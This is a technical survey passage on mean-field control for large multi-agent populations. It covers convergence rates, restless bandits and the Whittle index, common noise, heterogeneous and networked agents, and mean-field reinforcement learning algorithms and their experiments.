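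But a reactive policy has to perform well wherever random fluctuations may take the population. In the earlier example, agents move to state 0 or 1 at random, and one action gives a reward of 1 while the other gives 0. A policy could take the rewarded action only when exactly half the agents are in state 1. This policy is optimal for an infinite population that starts at one half, because the population stays there and receives a reward of 1 at every step. With 100 agents, the average reward after the first step is only about 0.08 per step.

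Agents that followed the predicted path would always take the rewarded action and receive a reward of 1. The reactive policy fails Motte and Pham's test because it is far from optimal at every distribution except one. A planner who evaluates policies only along the predicted path could not detect the problem.

### When the optimal strategies converge

Quite different strategies can have similar values, so a small policy loss does not imply that the mean-field policy resembles the best strategy for N agents. For particles that move continuously in space, Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove that the strategies themselves converge under certain conditions.

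The best velocity for particle i depends on the derivative of V_N with respect to that particle's position. Each particle is 1/N of the population, so this derivative is of order 1/N, and N times the derivative determines the velocity. In the limit, the corresponding quantity is the derivative of v with respect to moving a small piece of the population's mass. For sufficiently smooth costs, Theorem 2.7 shows that these two quantities differ by at most C/N on compact parts of the region of strong regularity, where the optimal mean-field plan is unique and v is smooth. The N-particle strategy and the mean-field policy therefore give nearly the same velocities at the same configuration.

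The result also shows that if the particles start independently from a suitable distribution inside the region, the optimally steered population stays close to the mean-field path with high probability.

Close velocities can make the policy loss much smaller than the value gap. If steering costs ½|α|², the loss from using velocities α instead of the optimal velocities α* is exactly

E[ ∫ (1/N) Σ_i ½ |α^i − α*^i|² dt ].

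Velocity errors of order 1/N produce a policy loss of order 1/N², although V_N and v typically differ by order 1/N. The value gap includes the loss that random fluctuations cause N agents under any strategy, whereas the policy loss comes only from responding to those fluctuations imperfectly.

This calculation holds while the population stays in the region where the velocities are close. The earlier bound on the probability that the population leaves a tube around the optimal path may be too weak to preserve the 1/N² rate overall.

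### Several optimal plans

Outside the region, the mean-field problem may have more than one optimal plan, and the agents then have to agree on one. Lacker's theorem guarantees that good strategies for N agents approach the set of optimal plans, but not that they converge to a single plan.

The earlier example shows the danger. Particles on a line earn a reward for moving their average away from 0 in either direction. In the limit, steering them all right at speed 1 is optimal, and so is steering them all left.

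| What the particles do | Average cost for large N | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| All steer towards the side where the average currently is | −½ − 1/N | 0.39/N |
| All steer right | −½ | 1.39/N |
| Half steer right and half steer left | About ½ | About 1 |

In the last row, every particle follows an optimal mean-field plan, but the two halves steer in opposite directions and cancel each other out. The particles incur the steering penalty without moving the average, and adding more particles does not help. The same thing happens if each particle's direction is set by its own coin toss.

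One fixed tie-breaking rule prevents this, and so does a single coin toss for the whole population. A policy that depends on the observed average does even better, because random fluctuations break the tie the same way for every particle, and the particles then move in the direction of the fluctuation. The optimal mean-field velocity jumps from −1 to 1 as the average crosses 0, so this policy is discontinuous at 0, where it is needed to break the tie.

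### Long horizons and restless bandits

Over a long horizon, a mean-field strategy must also bring the population to a good distribution and keep it there. The most detailed results on this concern restless bandits. A restless bandit problem has N identical projects, such as machines that need maintenance, and at each step the planner must work on exactly a fixed share α of them. Each project has finitely many states and is called "restless" because it keeps changing even when nobody works on it. The planner wants to maximize the long-run average reward per project.

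The projects affect one another only through the shared budget. If the planner has to meet the budget only on average over time, the problem reduces to a linear programme with one variable for each state-action pair, whatever N is. Its value R is an upper bound for every N, because any strategy that meets the budget at every step also meets it on average.

The best reward per project converges to R. Weber and Weiss (1990) proved this in continuous time in *On an index policy for restless bandits*. Hodge and Glazebrook (2010) outline the argument in *Asymptotic optimality of multi-action restless bandits*. If the projects start in the proportions that the relaxed optimum would produce in the long run, the relaxed policy uses exactly the permitted budget and nearly achieves R for a short time. In discrete time, Gast, Gaujal and Yan (2020) showed in *Exponential Convergence Rate for the Asymptotic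 Optimality of Whittle Index Policy* that the gap is at most of order 1/√N. These results don't require a stability condition, but they leave open which practical strategy achieves R.

Peter Whittle proposed an index rule in 1988. The index of a state is the smallest subsidy, paid for each project left alone, at which leaving a project in that state alone is optimal. The planner always works on the projects with the highest indices. This makes sense if raising the subsidy never makes the planner switch from leaving a project in a given state alone to working on it, a property called indexability. Whittle conjectured that the rule becomes optimal as N grows.

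Weber and Weiss proved the conjecture under one further condition, which later papers call the global attractor property. In the limit, the shares of projects in each state follow a deterministic differential equation, and this equation must lead to the same equilibrium from every starting point. Without this property, the shares can circle the optimal distribution forever.

Their counterexample has four states. According to *Bandit Processes and Index Policies* (Weber, 2013), the planner must work on 83.5% of the projects. At equilibrium, 83.6% are in the first three states, where working on a project yields a reward of 10. The rest are in the fourth state, where a project yields 10 if left alone and nothing if worked on. Every project therefore yields 10 at equilibrium, but the equilibrium is unstable, and the share of projects in each state keeps oscillating. Whenever fewer than 83.5%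 are in the first three states, the planner has to work on some in the fourth. The index rule yields 9.9993 per project, however large N is.

That is a loss of 0.007%, and Weber and Weiss judged from numerical work that such cases are extremely rare and the losses minuscule. They proved in their 1991 *Addendum to On an index policy for restless bandits* that such cases cannot occur in continuous time with three states. The shares of agents in the three states add up to one, so they move in a plane, and a classical criterion rules out cycles there.

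Later evidence is less reassuring. *Unichain and Aperiodicity are Sufficient for Asymptotic Optimality of Average-Reward Restless Bandits* (Hong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the condition failed in up to 20% of randomly generated discrete-time problems when most transition probabilities and rewards were small or zero. The failure rate therefore depends on which problems one considers typical.

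An infinite population would cycle too, so these failures are not caused by finite N. The index rule is optimal at the equilibrium but may perform badly at other distributions, much like the policy above that worked only at an exact even split.

Gast and colleagues prove that if the condition holds, the index rule's loss usually shrinks exponentially with N. The reason is the same as for the tolerance band in the even-split example. Near the equilibrium, the next distribution is a linear function of the current one, so upward and downward fluctuations cancel in expectation. They cause a loss only if they are large enough to change the state at which the budget runs out, where projects get only part of the attention they would get with a larger budget. If the equilibrium lies exactly on a boundary where that state changes, the dynamics have a kink there and the loss may be of order 1/√N. In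 experiments with 10 to 50 projects, the index rule came within 0.1% of the optimum away from a boundary and within about 4% on one.

*Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (Hong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces Follow-the-Virtual-Advice, a method designed to avoid relying on the global attractor property. It gives every project a simulated copy that follows the optimal policy for the relaxed problem. The copies are independent, like those in the coupling proof of propagation of chaos, but here they are part of the algorithm.

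1. Each copy draws an action from the relaxed policy.
2. The planner works on the projects whose copies call for it. If there are too many, it leaves some out, and if there are too few, it adds others.
3. If a project and its copy have the same state and take the same action, they move to the same next state. Otherwise the copy moves independently.

Because the copies are independent, the number of copies to be worked on is typically within order √N of the budget, so few projects have to deviate from their copies' actions. If the planner instead applies the relaxed policy to the real states, and most projects happen to be in states that need work, it has to refuse many of them, and the population may never recover. The loss of the new method is at most of order 1/√N. In discrete time, this bound requires the assumption that a project and its copy eventually reach the same state. In continuous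 time, it requires only the standard condition that each project has a single long-run regime.

The 2024 paper on unichain problems removed the meeting assumption. Its set-expansion policy picks a group of projects whose current states allow almost all of them to take their ideal actions, and enlarges the group as more projects approach the optimal distribution. *Achieving Exponential Asymptotic Optimality in Average-Reward Restless Bandits without Global Attractor Assumption* (Hong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) then combined this idea with a priority rule. Its two-set policy applies the priority rule to projects close to the optimal distribution and steers the others towards that distribution until they can join the first set.

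| Policy | Conditions beyond a single long-run regime | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | Indexability, global attractor | Tends to 0 |
| Whittle index | The same, and equilibrium away from a boundary | e^(−cN) |
| Follow-the-Virtual-Advice, discrete time | Projects meet their copies | 1/√N |
| Follow-the-Virtual-Advice, continuous time | None | 1/√N |
| Set-expansion | No periodic behaviour | 1/√N |
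| Two-set | No periodic behaviour, equilibrium away from a boundary, local stability | e^(−CN) |

Local stability means that small deviations from the optimal distribution die out under the priority rule. It is easier to check than the global property because it depends only on the eigenvalues of one matrix. Without local stability, taking the best actions near the optimum conflicts with keeping the projects there. For a large class of unstable problems, every policy falls short of the upper bound R by at least order 1/√N. The best strategy for N projects may fall short of R by just as much, so the policy loss could be smaller than the gap to R.

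The older condition, a global attractor, is still in use. *Lag* (2026), which studies how to assign reusable resources to arriving demand, assumes it to prove that its policy is optimal in the limit. The paper notes that researchers usually support this assumption with numerical evidence because it is hard to prove.

Restless bandits also test how pessimistic the general theory is for discounted rewards. The 2024 paper on unichain problems lists an older bound of order N^(log₂ √γ) for γ between ½ and 1. At γ = 0.9 this is N^(−0.076), the same rate that Motte and Pham's theorem gives for K_F = 1. Later policies achieve 1/√N for every fixed γ, with constants that grow at least as fast as the square of the effective horizon. For restless bandits, then, the very slow rate came from the method of analysis and the choice of policy, and a planner with an effective horizon of ten steps (γ = 0.9)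 can avoid it.

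## Shared shocks, different kinds of agents and networks

So far, we have assumed that agents have independent shocks, are alike, and affect one another equally. A real delivery fleet violates all three assumptions. A snowstorm slows every vehicle at once, vans and bicycles behave differently, and some drivers share streets while others never meet. Most of the theory still holds without these assumptions if each agent has only a small influence on any other, but the limit problem may become random or much larger.

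### Common noise

To see what a shared shock does, add one to the earlier two-state example. Before each step, a single coin toss for the whole population sets Z to 1 or −1. Each agent is then next in state 1 with probability

p = 0.2 + 0.6m + 0.1Z,

independently of the others given m and Z. In an infinite population the private draws average out, but Z does not:

m_{t+1} − 0.5 = 0.6 (m_t − 0.5) + 0.1 Z_{t+1}.

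The long-run variance of m is therefore 0.01/(1 − 0.36) = 0.0156. With N agents, the private draws add about 0.37/N to it.

| Agents | Typical deviation of m from 0.5 | Typical deviation of m from the limit path with the same shared shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.139 | 0.060 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.0060 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.125 | 0.0006 |
| Infinite population | 0.125 | 0 |

A larger population follows the limit path more closely, but that path is random. The correlation between any two agents stays at about 0.06, however many agents there are.

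Propagation of chaos still holds conditionally on the shared shocks. For any k agents and any fixed time t,

P(X_t^1 = x_1, …, X_t^k = x_k | Z_1, …, Z_t) → μ_t(x_1) ⋯ μ_t(x_k),

where μ_t is now the law of one agent given Z_1, …, Z_t. Different shocks lead to a different μ_t, so the empirical distribution converges to a random distribution. This is the structure that de Finetti's theorem describes.

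The coupling proof changes only in that each agent and its copy must receive the same shared shocks as well as the same private ones. Once the shared shocks are fixed, the copies are independent and their sampling error is as small as before. The rate in N therefore stays the same if the Lipschitz condition holds for every value of the shared shock.

Leaving the shared shock out of the limit causes an error that adding agents does not remove. If the reward is −(m − ½)², its long-run average is −0.0193 with 100 agents, −0.0156 in the correct limit, which includes the shock, and 0 in a limit that omits it.

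The lifted problem also becomes random. The next distribution depends on the next shared shock Z, and the Bellman equation regains the expectation that it lost when private noise averaged out:

v(μ) = sup over h of { r(μ, h) + γ E[ v(Φ(μ, h, Z)) ] }.

A planner can no longer calculate the population's path in advance, so a fixed timetable of rules may do badly even with infinitely many agents. Recall the particles on a line that pay ½α² for steering and, at time T, half the square of their average position. If a shared random movement as strong as the private one also pushes all of them, the costs are

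The value is (1 + 1/N) ln(1 + T) for particles that react to the current average and (1 + 1/N) T for particles that follow the timetable.

For T = 10 and a very large population, the two costs are 2.4 and 10. Without the shared movement, both would tend to zero. The particles don't have to observe one another if they observe the shared shocks, because they can work out the limit path from those.

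### Random draws by the planner

A planner who tosses one coin for everybody also creates common noise. If one toss assigns every sender in the earlier link example to the shared link with probability 0.4, the fraction using it has variance 0.24 for every N, whereas separate draws would give 0.24/N. Carmona and Laurière therefore treat common randomisation, along with common noise, as something that can keep a population correlated in the limit.

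Unlike a snowstorm, this randomness is optional. As shown earlier, an optimal policy can do without it, except possibly when the planner has to meet a budget on average.

### A shared state that agents can influence

Some shared conditions depend on what the agents do. Traffic affects every vehicle in a fleet, and the fleet adds to the traffic. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2023), in *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, model this with a global state g that all agents observe. Its next value is drawn from P_G(μ, g, ν), a distribution that depends on the population's states and actions. Given the current states and actions, the agents' next local states and the next global state are independent.

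The usual proof bounds the distance between the finite population and a deterministic limit path. Here the limit path is random, and if the global state g differs between the finite and infinite systems, their populations can move apart. Adding g to each agent's own state would not solve this, because all agents would then share a random component and the law of large numbers would not apply.

Mondal and colleagues instead compare expected rewards through a chain of hybrid systems. In the k-th hybrid, N agents run for k steps, and an infinite population takes over from the distribution and global state they have reached. Neighbouring hybrids differ in only one step. In that step, the agents' states have a sampling error of order 1/√N, and the probabilities of the next global state change by at most L_G times the error in the action fractions, where L_G is the Lipschitz constant of P_G. Adding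 up the steps gives a value error of order

(√|X| + √|U|) / √N,

which does not depend on the number of global states. An informal argument explains why. We can draw the next global state for two neighbouring hybrids so that they agree except with a probability of order 1/√N. If they disagree, the values differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ), however many global states there are.

With the constants of the earlier numerical example (four states, two actions, γ = 0.5) and L_G = 0.1, the bound is 52.7/√N, so about 278,000 agents are enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Without a global state, about 231,000 are enough. For L_G = 1, the bound rises to 94.6/√N. If the agents can't influence the global state, as with the weather, L_G is zero and the bound is 48.1/√N, the same as without a global state.

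The rewards and local transitions can depend on g in any way, even abruptly, but P_G must vary smoothly with the population. An alarm that sounds whenever more than half the agents are in state 1 violates this condition, because fluctuations of size 1/√N can determine whether it sounds. The theorem still requires shared, smooth policies and fairly strong discounting.

The paper's motivating example is ride-hailing, where nearby cars see the same potential passengers. The global state can include a demand map of the whole city, since the size of that state does not matter. But if two cars compete for one passenger, their next states remain dependent even given the map and their actions, and the theorem excludes that kind of dependence.

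### Several classes of agents

A fleet of vans and bicycles has two classes, each with its own rewards and transition probabilities. With K classes, the limit has one representative agent per class. Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, bound the value error for policies that all members of a class share. Let N_k be the size of class k and N the size of the whole population. The bound depends on how the classes influence one another:

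- If agents respond to the share of the whole population that belongs to each class and is in each state, the error is at most of order (√|X| + √|U|) · (1/N) Σ_k √N_k.
- If agents respond to the distribution within each class, it is at most of order (√|X| + √|U|) · Σ_k 1/√N_k.

Congestion caused by lorries is an example of the first kind, since a few lorries cause little of it. The fraction of repair crews that are free is an example of the second, since it may matter to everyone even if there are few crews. With only one class, both bounds reduce to the rate of Gu and colleagues.

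The table gives the sums over classes for 10,000 agents, without the other constants.

| Class sizes | Shares of the whole population | Distributions within classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.0141 | 0.0283 |
| 9,900 and 100 | 0.0110 | 0.110 |
| 9,999 and 1 | 0.0101 | 1.01 |
| 100 classes of 100 | 0.100 | 10 |

A small class hardly affects the first bound but dominates the second. With 100 repair crews, the second sum stays above 0.1 no matter how many other agents join. With the constants of the earlier example and classes of 9,900 and 100 agents, the first full bound is 0.54 and the second is 10.6, which is useless because it exceeds the whole range of possible values.

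The earlier coin-toss example shows that both rates can occur. Let m_k be the fraction of class k that chooses the first option. If the reward is minus the sum of the distances |m_k − ½|, the expected loss is about 0.40 Σ_k 1/√N_k. If we weight each distance by the class's share of the population, the loss is about 0.40 (1/N) Σ_k √N_k.

Under the second kind of influence, the condition on the discount factor γ also becomes stricter as the number of classes grows. With Lipschitz constants of 0.1 for transitions and policies, Mondal and colleagues require γ to be below 0.76 for one class, 0.61 for two and 0.2 for ten. Under the first kind, the bound stays at 0.76 for any number of classes.

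In a third case, the classes differ but respond only to the distribution of the whole population, without regard to class. The published bound is then of order

(√|X| + √|U|) · [ (A/N) Σ_k √N_k + B/√N ],

where A and B are constants. The first term still grows with the number of classes, but this seems to be a limitation of the proof. In a coupling argument, each agent can have a copy from its own class. The copies are independent, though not identically distributed, and the sampling error of their overall distribution is still of order 1/√N. The error for a fixed smooth policy therefore has this order even if every agent is different. The planner's problem does grow with the number of classes, because the planner has to track the distribution of each one.

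Mondal and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor if there are too many classes. This is right for the first two cases. With K classes of equal size, the first sum is √(K/N), which stays at 1 as N grows if every agent forms its own class.

### One influential agent

A class of one can't be averaged. Suppose a dispatcher is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, redrawn at every step. Each of N drivers is then in state 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the dispatcher's state. If m is the fraction of drivers in state 1 and the reward is m(1 − m), its expected value is

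0.16 − 0.16/N.

A limit that replaced the dispatcher with an average would put half the drivers in state 1 and predict a reward of 0.25, which is wrong for every N.

Major–minor models avoid this mistake by keeping the influential agent (the major agent) separate and taking the limit only over the others (the minor agents). The major agent's state remains random, and the minor agents are nearly independent given its path. In the lifted problem, the state is the pair (y, μ), where y is the major agent's state and μ is the distribution of the minor agents. The planner chooses an action for the major agent and a rule for the minor agents. In the dispatcher example, this gives the correct limit of 0.16.

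The theorem on shared global states can give an error bound if we treat y as the global state. Once the planner fixes the major agent's policy, that policy becomes part of P_G. If the policy varies smoothly with μ and the major agent affects the others only through its state, the value error is of order 1/√N, where N is the number of minor agents. The bound has the same constant for all major policies that share a Lipschitz constant, so it also holds for the best of them. The same argument covers two or three major agents, but the planner has to track their joint state exactly, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of major agents.

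### Networks with many links

On a network, different agents can face different averages. Give agent i the label i/N, and let w_ij, between 0 and 1, be the weight of its link to agent j. In Hu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Graphon Mean-Field Control for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agent i responds to the weighted distribution

μ^i(x) = (1/N) Σ_j w_ij · 1[agent j is in state x].

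As N grows, the table of weights may approach a graphon, a symmetric function W(α, β) that gives the strength of the link between labels α and β. The table and the graphon are close if the total weight between any two groups of agents, divided by N², is nearly the same in both. The cut norm measures the largest such difference over all pairs of groups.

A network can converge to a graphon even if its individual links don't converge. If every pair of agents is linked with probability 0.8, each weight is 0 or 1, but the graphon is 0.8 everywhere. With 100 agents, each has about 80 links, give or take 4. With 10,000, each has about 8,000, give or take 40, so the relative differences disappear as the number of agents grows. Other graphons describe communities, with stronger links within communities than between them, or agents on a circle whose links weaken with distance.

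In the limit problem, agents with label α have their own distribution μ^α and respond to the integral of W(α, β) μ^β over β. Hu and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary mean-field problem if we treat the label as a fixed part of the agent's state. Their Theorem 3.7 assumes that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz in the weighted distribution, that the policies are Lipschitz in the labels, and that W is at least piecewise Lipschitz in the labels. Under these assumptions, the best N-agent value converges to the graphon value. If the network approaches its graphon at rate 1/√N, the values converge at the same rate.

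The theorem states the 1/√N rate without a condition on γ, but the rate requires one. The earlier example, in which agents adopt the majority state among three others, is a special case with all weights equal to 1, and for γ = 0.9 its error shrinks only like N^(−0.13). The theorem also covers N agents with separate policies, but the proof treats these policies as a step function of the label. This function jumps wherever neighbouring agents have different policies, which violates the smoothness assumption, so the proof supports the theorem only for policies that vary smoothly with the label.

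To compute a policy, Hu and colleagues divide the labels into M blocks and treat the agents in each block as identical. This adds an error of order 1/M if γ(L_P + 1) < 1. With two states, two actions and ten blocks, the lifted problem has 30 dimensions instead of 3.

Their experiments used an epidemic model and a malware model, each on three kinds of graphon. They trained a policy on the ten-block limit problem and ran it in populations of 10 to 100 agents, with 1,000 simulations for each population size. The average reward came closer to that of the limit problem as the population grew. The gap between the two measures the error for one learned policy. The experiments did not compute the agents' best joint strategy, so they don't show how much reward the agents lost compared with it.

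With 40 agents, the graphon method earned a higher reward in 14 of 18 comparisons with three other learning algorithms. This count uses −16.94 for one reward printed as 16.94, since rewards in that problem can't be positive. However, Hu and colleagues trained the graphon method for 1,000 iterations and the others for only 200, so part of the advantage may come from longer training.

### Labelled agents with common noise

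Samy Mekkaoui and Huyên Pham combine labels with common noise in *Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise*. An agent's next state depends on its label, state and action, on a private and a shared shock, and on the joint distribution of all agents' labels, states and actions. The lifted state is the distribution of label–state pairs, with the labels spread evenly between 0 and 1. The shared shocks make this distribution random.

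The comparison covers every joint strategy. The best N-agent value differs from the limit value by at most

C ( M_N^κ + ε_N + (ε′_N)^κ ).

M_N is the expected sampling error for triples of label, state and action. The other two terms measure how far the N-agent rewards (ε_N) and dynamics (ε′_N) are from those of the limit, for example because the network has not yet reached its graphon. The exponent κ is again the one from Motte and Pham's theorem. (The theorem prints the reward's Lipschitz constant in the exponent, but the proof uses that of the dynamics.)

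Labels add one dimension to the sampling problem. If states and actions together have three dimensions, M_N falls like N^(−1/4) instead of N^(−1/3), and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many agents instead of 1,000. With finitely many states and actions, the label is the only continuous variable, so M_N still falls like N^(−1/2).

Motte and Pham's assumptions carry over, and rewards and dynamics must also be Lipschitz in the label. For the dynamics, this must hold for every value of the shared shock. But the value theorem does not need Hu and colleagues' assumption that policies vary smoothly with the label. Mekkaoui and Pham compare populations using a distance that allows mass to move between nearby labels. This makes the space of distributions compact, which the proof needs. A distance that compared each label's distribution separately would generally not give a compact space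 without extra restrictions.

As stated, this smoothness requirement excludes a network of randomly drawn links, because the weights in such a network jump between 0 and 1 from one label to the next. Hu and colleagues allow such links.

A planner can also transfer a limit policy to N agents in the two ways described earlier, by assigning actions centrally or by letting each agent apply the policy on its own. The policy then takes each agent's label as well as its state as input. The policy loss is of the same order as the value bound, plus the error of the limit policy. If the agents act for themselves, the policy must also vary smoothly with the label.

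### Networks with few links

Hu and colleagues assume a dense network, in which the number of links per agent grows in proportion to N, and leave sparse networks to future work. If each agent has only four neighbours, the graphon is zero because 4/N goes to zero as N grows. Dividing by N as above would then remove the interaction from the limit.

Dividing by the number of neighbours preserves the interaction as N grows, but an average over a fixed number of neighbours still fluctuates however large N is. If agents toss fair coins, the fraction of heads among four neighbours has mean ½ and standard deviation 0.25 for every N. Suppose each agent's reward is minus the distance of this fraction from ½. The average reward is then −0.1875, while a mean-field calculation gives 0. With 100 neighbours the average reward is −0.040, so the accuracy of the mean-field calculation depends on the number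 of neighbours rather than the size of the population.

Nearby agents also remain dependent. Suppose the agents are on a ring, and each is in state 1 at the next step with probability 0.2 plus 0.6 times the fraction of its two neighbours now in state 1. If independent fair coin tosses set the starting states, two agents on either side of a third have a correlation of 0.09 after one step. In the original example, where agents respond to the whole population, the corresponding correlation was 0.36/N.

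A different limit exists if the surroundings of a typical agent settle into a fixed pattern as the network grows. Probabilists call it the local limit. For the ring, it is an infinite line, and for a large random network with four links per agent, it is an infinite tree, because short loops become rare. If agents use only their neighbours' states, an agent's state after t steps depends only on agents at most t links away. One can therefore calculate its distribution from a finite piece of the tree, which contains

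2 · 3^t − 1

agents. This is 17 agents for two steps and 118,097 for ten. N has disappeared from the problem, but its size now grows exponentially with the horizon, and no single representative agent is enough.

Random fluctuations in the population average still shrink as N grows. If the starting states are independent, two agents more than 2t links apart share no influences after t steps, so their states are still independent. Each agent is therefore correlated with only a bounded number of others, and the variance of the population average is of order 1/N. As the network grows, a local policy's value converges to its value on the infinite tree, which generally differs from the value given by the mean-field formula.

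The calculation becomes manageable if influence fades with distance. Under the rule used on the ring, the combined influence of all agents t links away is at most 0.6^t, which is about 8% for t = 5. On the tree, a neighborhood of radius 5 contains 485 agents. Methods that use local policies on sparse networks rely on this kind of decay.

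## What learning algorithms gain and what experiments show

So far the planner has known the rewards and transition probabilities. A learning algorithm has to estimate them or their consequences from data, and what it learns about N agents can then be wrong for three reasons:

- The mean-field limit replaces N agents with infinitely many.
- A finite grid or a neural network stands in for the continuous space of distributions and rules.
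- The data are limited.

The first error shrinks as N grows, and more data doesn't reduce it. The other two don't depend on N if the algorithm learns the lifted problem from mean-field data. The size of the grid and the number of samples needed to fill it then depend on |X|, |U| and the required accuracy. This is an advantage over a joint Q-table, whose size grows exponentially with N.

Carmona and Laurière show how the second and third errors add up in tabular Q-learning. They round the population's distribution to a grid after each step and let the planner use deterministic rules only. By their Theorem 5.2, with high probability every learned value is within

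ε + C ε_S

of the true value for such rules, where ε is the learning error and ε_S the largest rounding error. With γ = 0.9 and all Lipschitz constants equal to 1, C is 10.9, as before, so with ε_S = 0.1 the values could be wrong by 1.09 even after unlimited training.

A Q-table with accurate values may still not identify the best rule. If the best and second-best rules differ in value by less than twice the table's error e, the table may rank them in the wrong order. A finer grid reduces the error, but it may also contain distributions at which two rules are almost equally good. Carmona and Laurière therefore prove convergence to the optimal rules only if the error shrinks faster than the smallest gap between the best and second-best values. A wrong ranking matters less for the reward, because acting on the table loses at most 2e/(1 − γ), whichever rule it selects.

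For larger problems, two neural networks replace the table. One estimates the cost of a distribution and a rule, and the other maps each distribution to a rule. This avoids a grid over distributions, but the theorem for tables doesn't bound the networks' error.

### A kernel method for the lifted problem

Gu and colleagues designed an algorithm, MFC-K-Q, for the lifted problem with randomised rules. It has three steps.

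1. Choose a grid of pairs (μ, h) such that every possible pair is within ε of a grid point.
2. Explore. After each step, add the observed reward and the next distribution to the averages kept at every grid point within ε of the current pair.
3. Once every grid point has data, run value iteration on the grid. The next distribution usually falls between grid points, so a kernel estimates its value as a weighted average of nearby entries.

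(In the printed algorithm, the second step averages the current distribution where it needs the next one.)

Without common noise, the lifted problem is deterministic, so Q-learning needs to visit each table entry only once. In an ordinary stochastic problem, it has to visit each entry many times to average out the noise.

Theorem 6.5 bounds the difference between the learned Q-function and that of N agents by a multiple of ε plus a multiple of 1/√N. The first term is flawed because it doesn't shrink to zero as the grid gets finer. It contains the product of ε and the Lipschitz constant of the kernel weights. Those weights have to fall to zero within a distance of order ε, so their Lipschitz constant is at least of order 1/ε.

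The result can be repaired by using the smoothness of the true Q-function instead of the smoothness of the weights. The grid and sampling errors together are then at most

3(R + 2L_r) ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(2L_P + 1))),

whatever the kernel. With the constants of the earlier numerical example (four states, two actions, γ = 0.5), this is 30ε. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes ε = 0.0033 and about 2 × 10^17 grid points, so the grid is as much of an obstacle as the hundreds of thousands of agents that the approximation bound asks for.

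### How much data the algorithm needs

A grid with ε = 0.1 has about ten million points in this example. If a simulator can start from any distribution, ten million queries fill the table. An algorithm that can explore only by acting must also reach every distribution.

Gu and colleagues assume that some sequence of fewer than M rules leads from any distribution to the neighbourhood of any other. If there are H rules on the grid and the planner picks among them at random, the expected time to visit every grid point is at most

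(M + 1) · H^(M+1) · ln(number of grid points).

With H = 10^4 and M = 2, the value at which one step is always enough, the bound is about 5 × 10^13 steps. The paper describes the requirement as polynomial in 1/ε, which is true if M stays bounded as the grid gets finer. After Theorem 6.5 it gives a figure of order log(1/ε), but no algorithm can visit (1/ε)^7 grid points in so few steps.

The assumption that every distribution is reachable is also strong. In the earlier two-state example, an agent is next in state 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.6m. After one step, at most 80% of an infinite population can ever be in state 1, so exploration will never provide data about larger shares.

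If the data come from a real population, N matters again for two reasons. Each sample requires running or simulating all N agents, which takes more work as N grows. The observed next distribution also fluctuates, though less in larger populations. With four states, its expected ℓ1 error is at most √(3/N). One visit per grid point therefore keeps the expected error to at most 0.1 with 300 or more agents, while 30 agents need about ten visits per grid point for the same bound.

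### The traffic experiment

Gu and colleagues tested MFC-K-Q on the shared network link described earlier, with a capacity of 0.4 per sender and γ = 0.5. The reward was 30 times the throughput, minus 10 times the squared latency, minus 50 times the loss. They varied the population from 5 to 100 senders in steps of 5, ran each policy from 500 random starting states for 30 rounds, and repeated the experiment 20 times.

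There were three rivals:

- Deep PPQ, a deep-learning method for congestion control
- PCC Vivace, a protocol in which each sender adjusts its own rate
- MFQ, an earlier mean-field Q-learning method that rounds to the nearest grid point

Deep PPQ did best with fewer than 35 senders, but its performance got worse as the population grew. Above 40 senders, MFC-K-Q earned more than all three rivals, though the abstract puts the threshold at 50. PCC Vivace did worst. The mean-field policy did relatively poorly in small populations and well in large ones, as we would expect from the theory.

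A separate comparison isolates the representation error by varying only the interpolation method, with the same mean-field limit, population and grid width of 0.1. For 65 or more senders, the average reward was 1.4 with a triangular kernel, 1.2 when the algorithm averaged the three nearest grid points, and 1.07 when it used only the nearest one, almost a quarter less than with the triangular kernel. For 10 or fewer senders, the choice of kernel made little difference because multiples of 0.1 represent such small populations well.

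Several features of the experiment limit what it can tell us about mean-field methods in general.

- With γ = 0.5 the effective horizon is two steps, so errors had little time to build up.
- MFC-K-Q could query a mean-field simulator once at every grid point, whereas Deep PPQ and PCC Vivace worked in the N-agent environment. Part of its advantage may come from better data.
- The rivals all date from before 2021, and two of them were built for congestion control rather than for cooperative learning in general.

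The test problem also fails the theorem's discount condition. Just above capacity, the loss probability (F − c)/F rises at a rate of 1/c = 2.5, so L_P is at least 1.25 and the condition requires γ to be below 0.29. The good results at γ = 0.5 are therefore evidence that the method works in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

The experiment also did not measure how much the senders lost compared with their best joint strategy, although that may have been possible. The settings include M = 2, which appears to be both the number of queue lengths and the number of sending rates. If so, the exact count table for 100 senders has only 176,851 entries, and value iteration could have found the optimum for every N in the test.

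### Training on a mean-field or an N-agent simulator

A mean-field simulator returns the next distribution of an infinite population, and a population simulator returns the next states of N agents. Carmona and Laurière study both simulators for linear-quadratic problems, where the best policy is a linear formula with a few coefficients, called gains. A policy-gradient method changes the gains slightly, measures how the cost changes, and moves the gains in the direction that lowers it.

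A small example shows how the choice of simulator affects what such a method can learn. Each agent has a position on a line, all starting at 0. At every step it moves by an amount α that the policy chooses, plus a private shock of variance 1 and possibly a shock shared by everyone. The cost per step is the square of the average position plus the average of α², and γ = 0.9. The policy moves every agent by −L times the average position, so L is the only gain to learn. If the shared shock has variance s², the expected discounted cost with N agents is

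(s² + 1/N) · 9(1 + L²) / (1 − 0.9(1 − L)²).

The mean-field cost is the same formula without 1/N.

| Simulator | Shared shock | Cost with L = 0 | Cost with L = 0.588 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | Variance 1 | 90 | 14.3 |
| 100 agents | Variance 1 | 90.9 | 14.4 |
| Mean-field | None | 0 | 0 |
| 100 agents | None | 0.90 | 0.14 |

Changing the number of agents only multiplies the cost by a constant, so L = 0.588 is the best gain for every N. With a shared shock, a learning algorithm can find this gain using either simulator.

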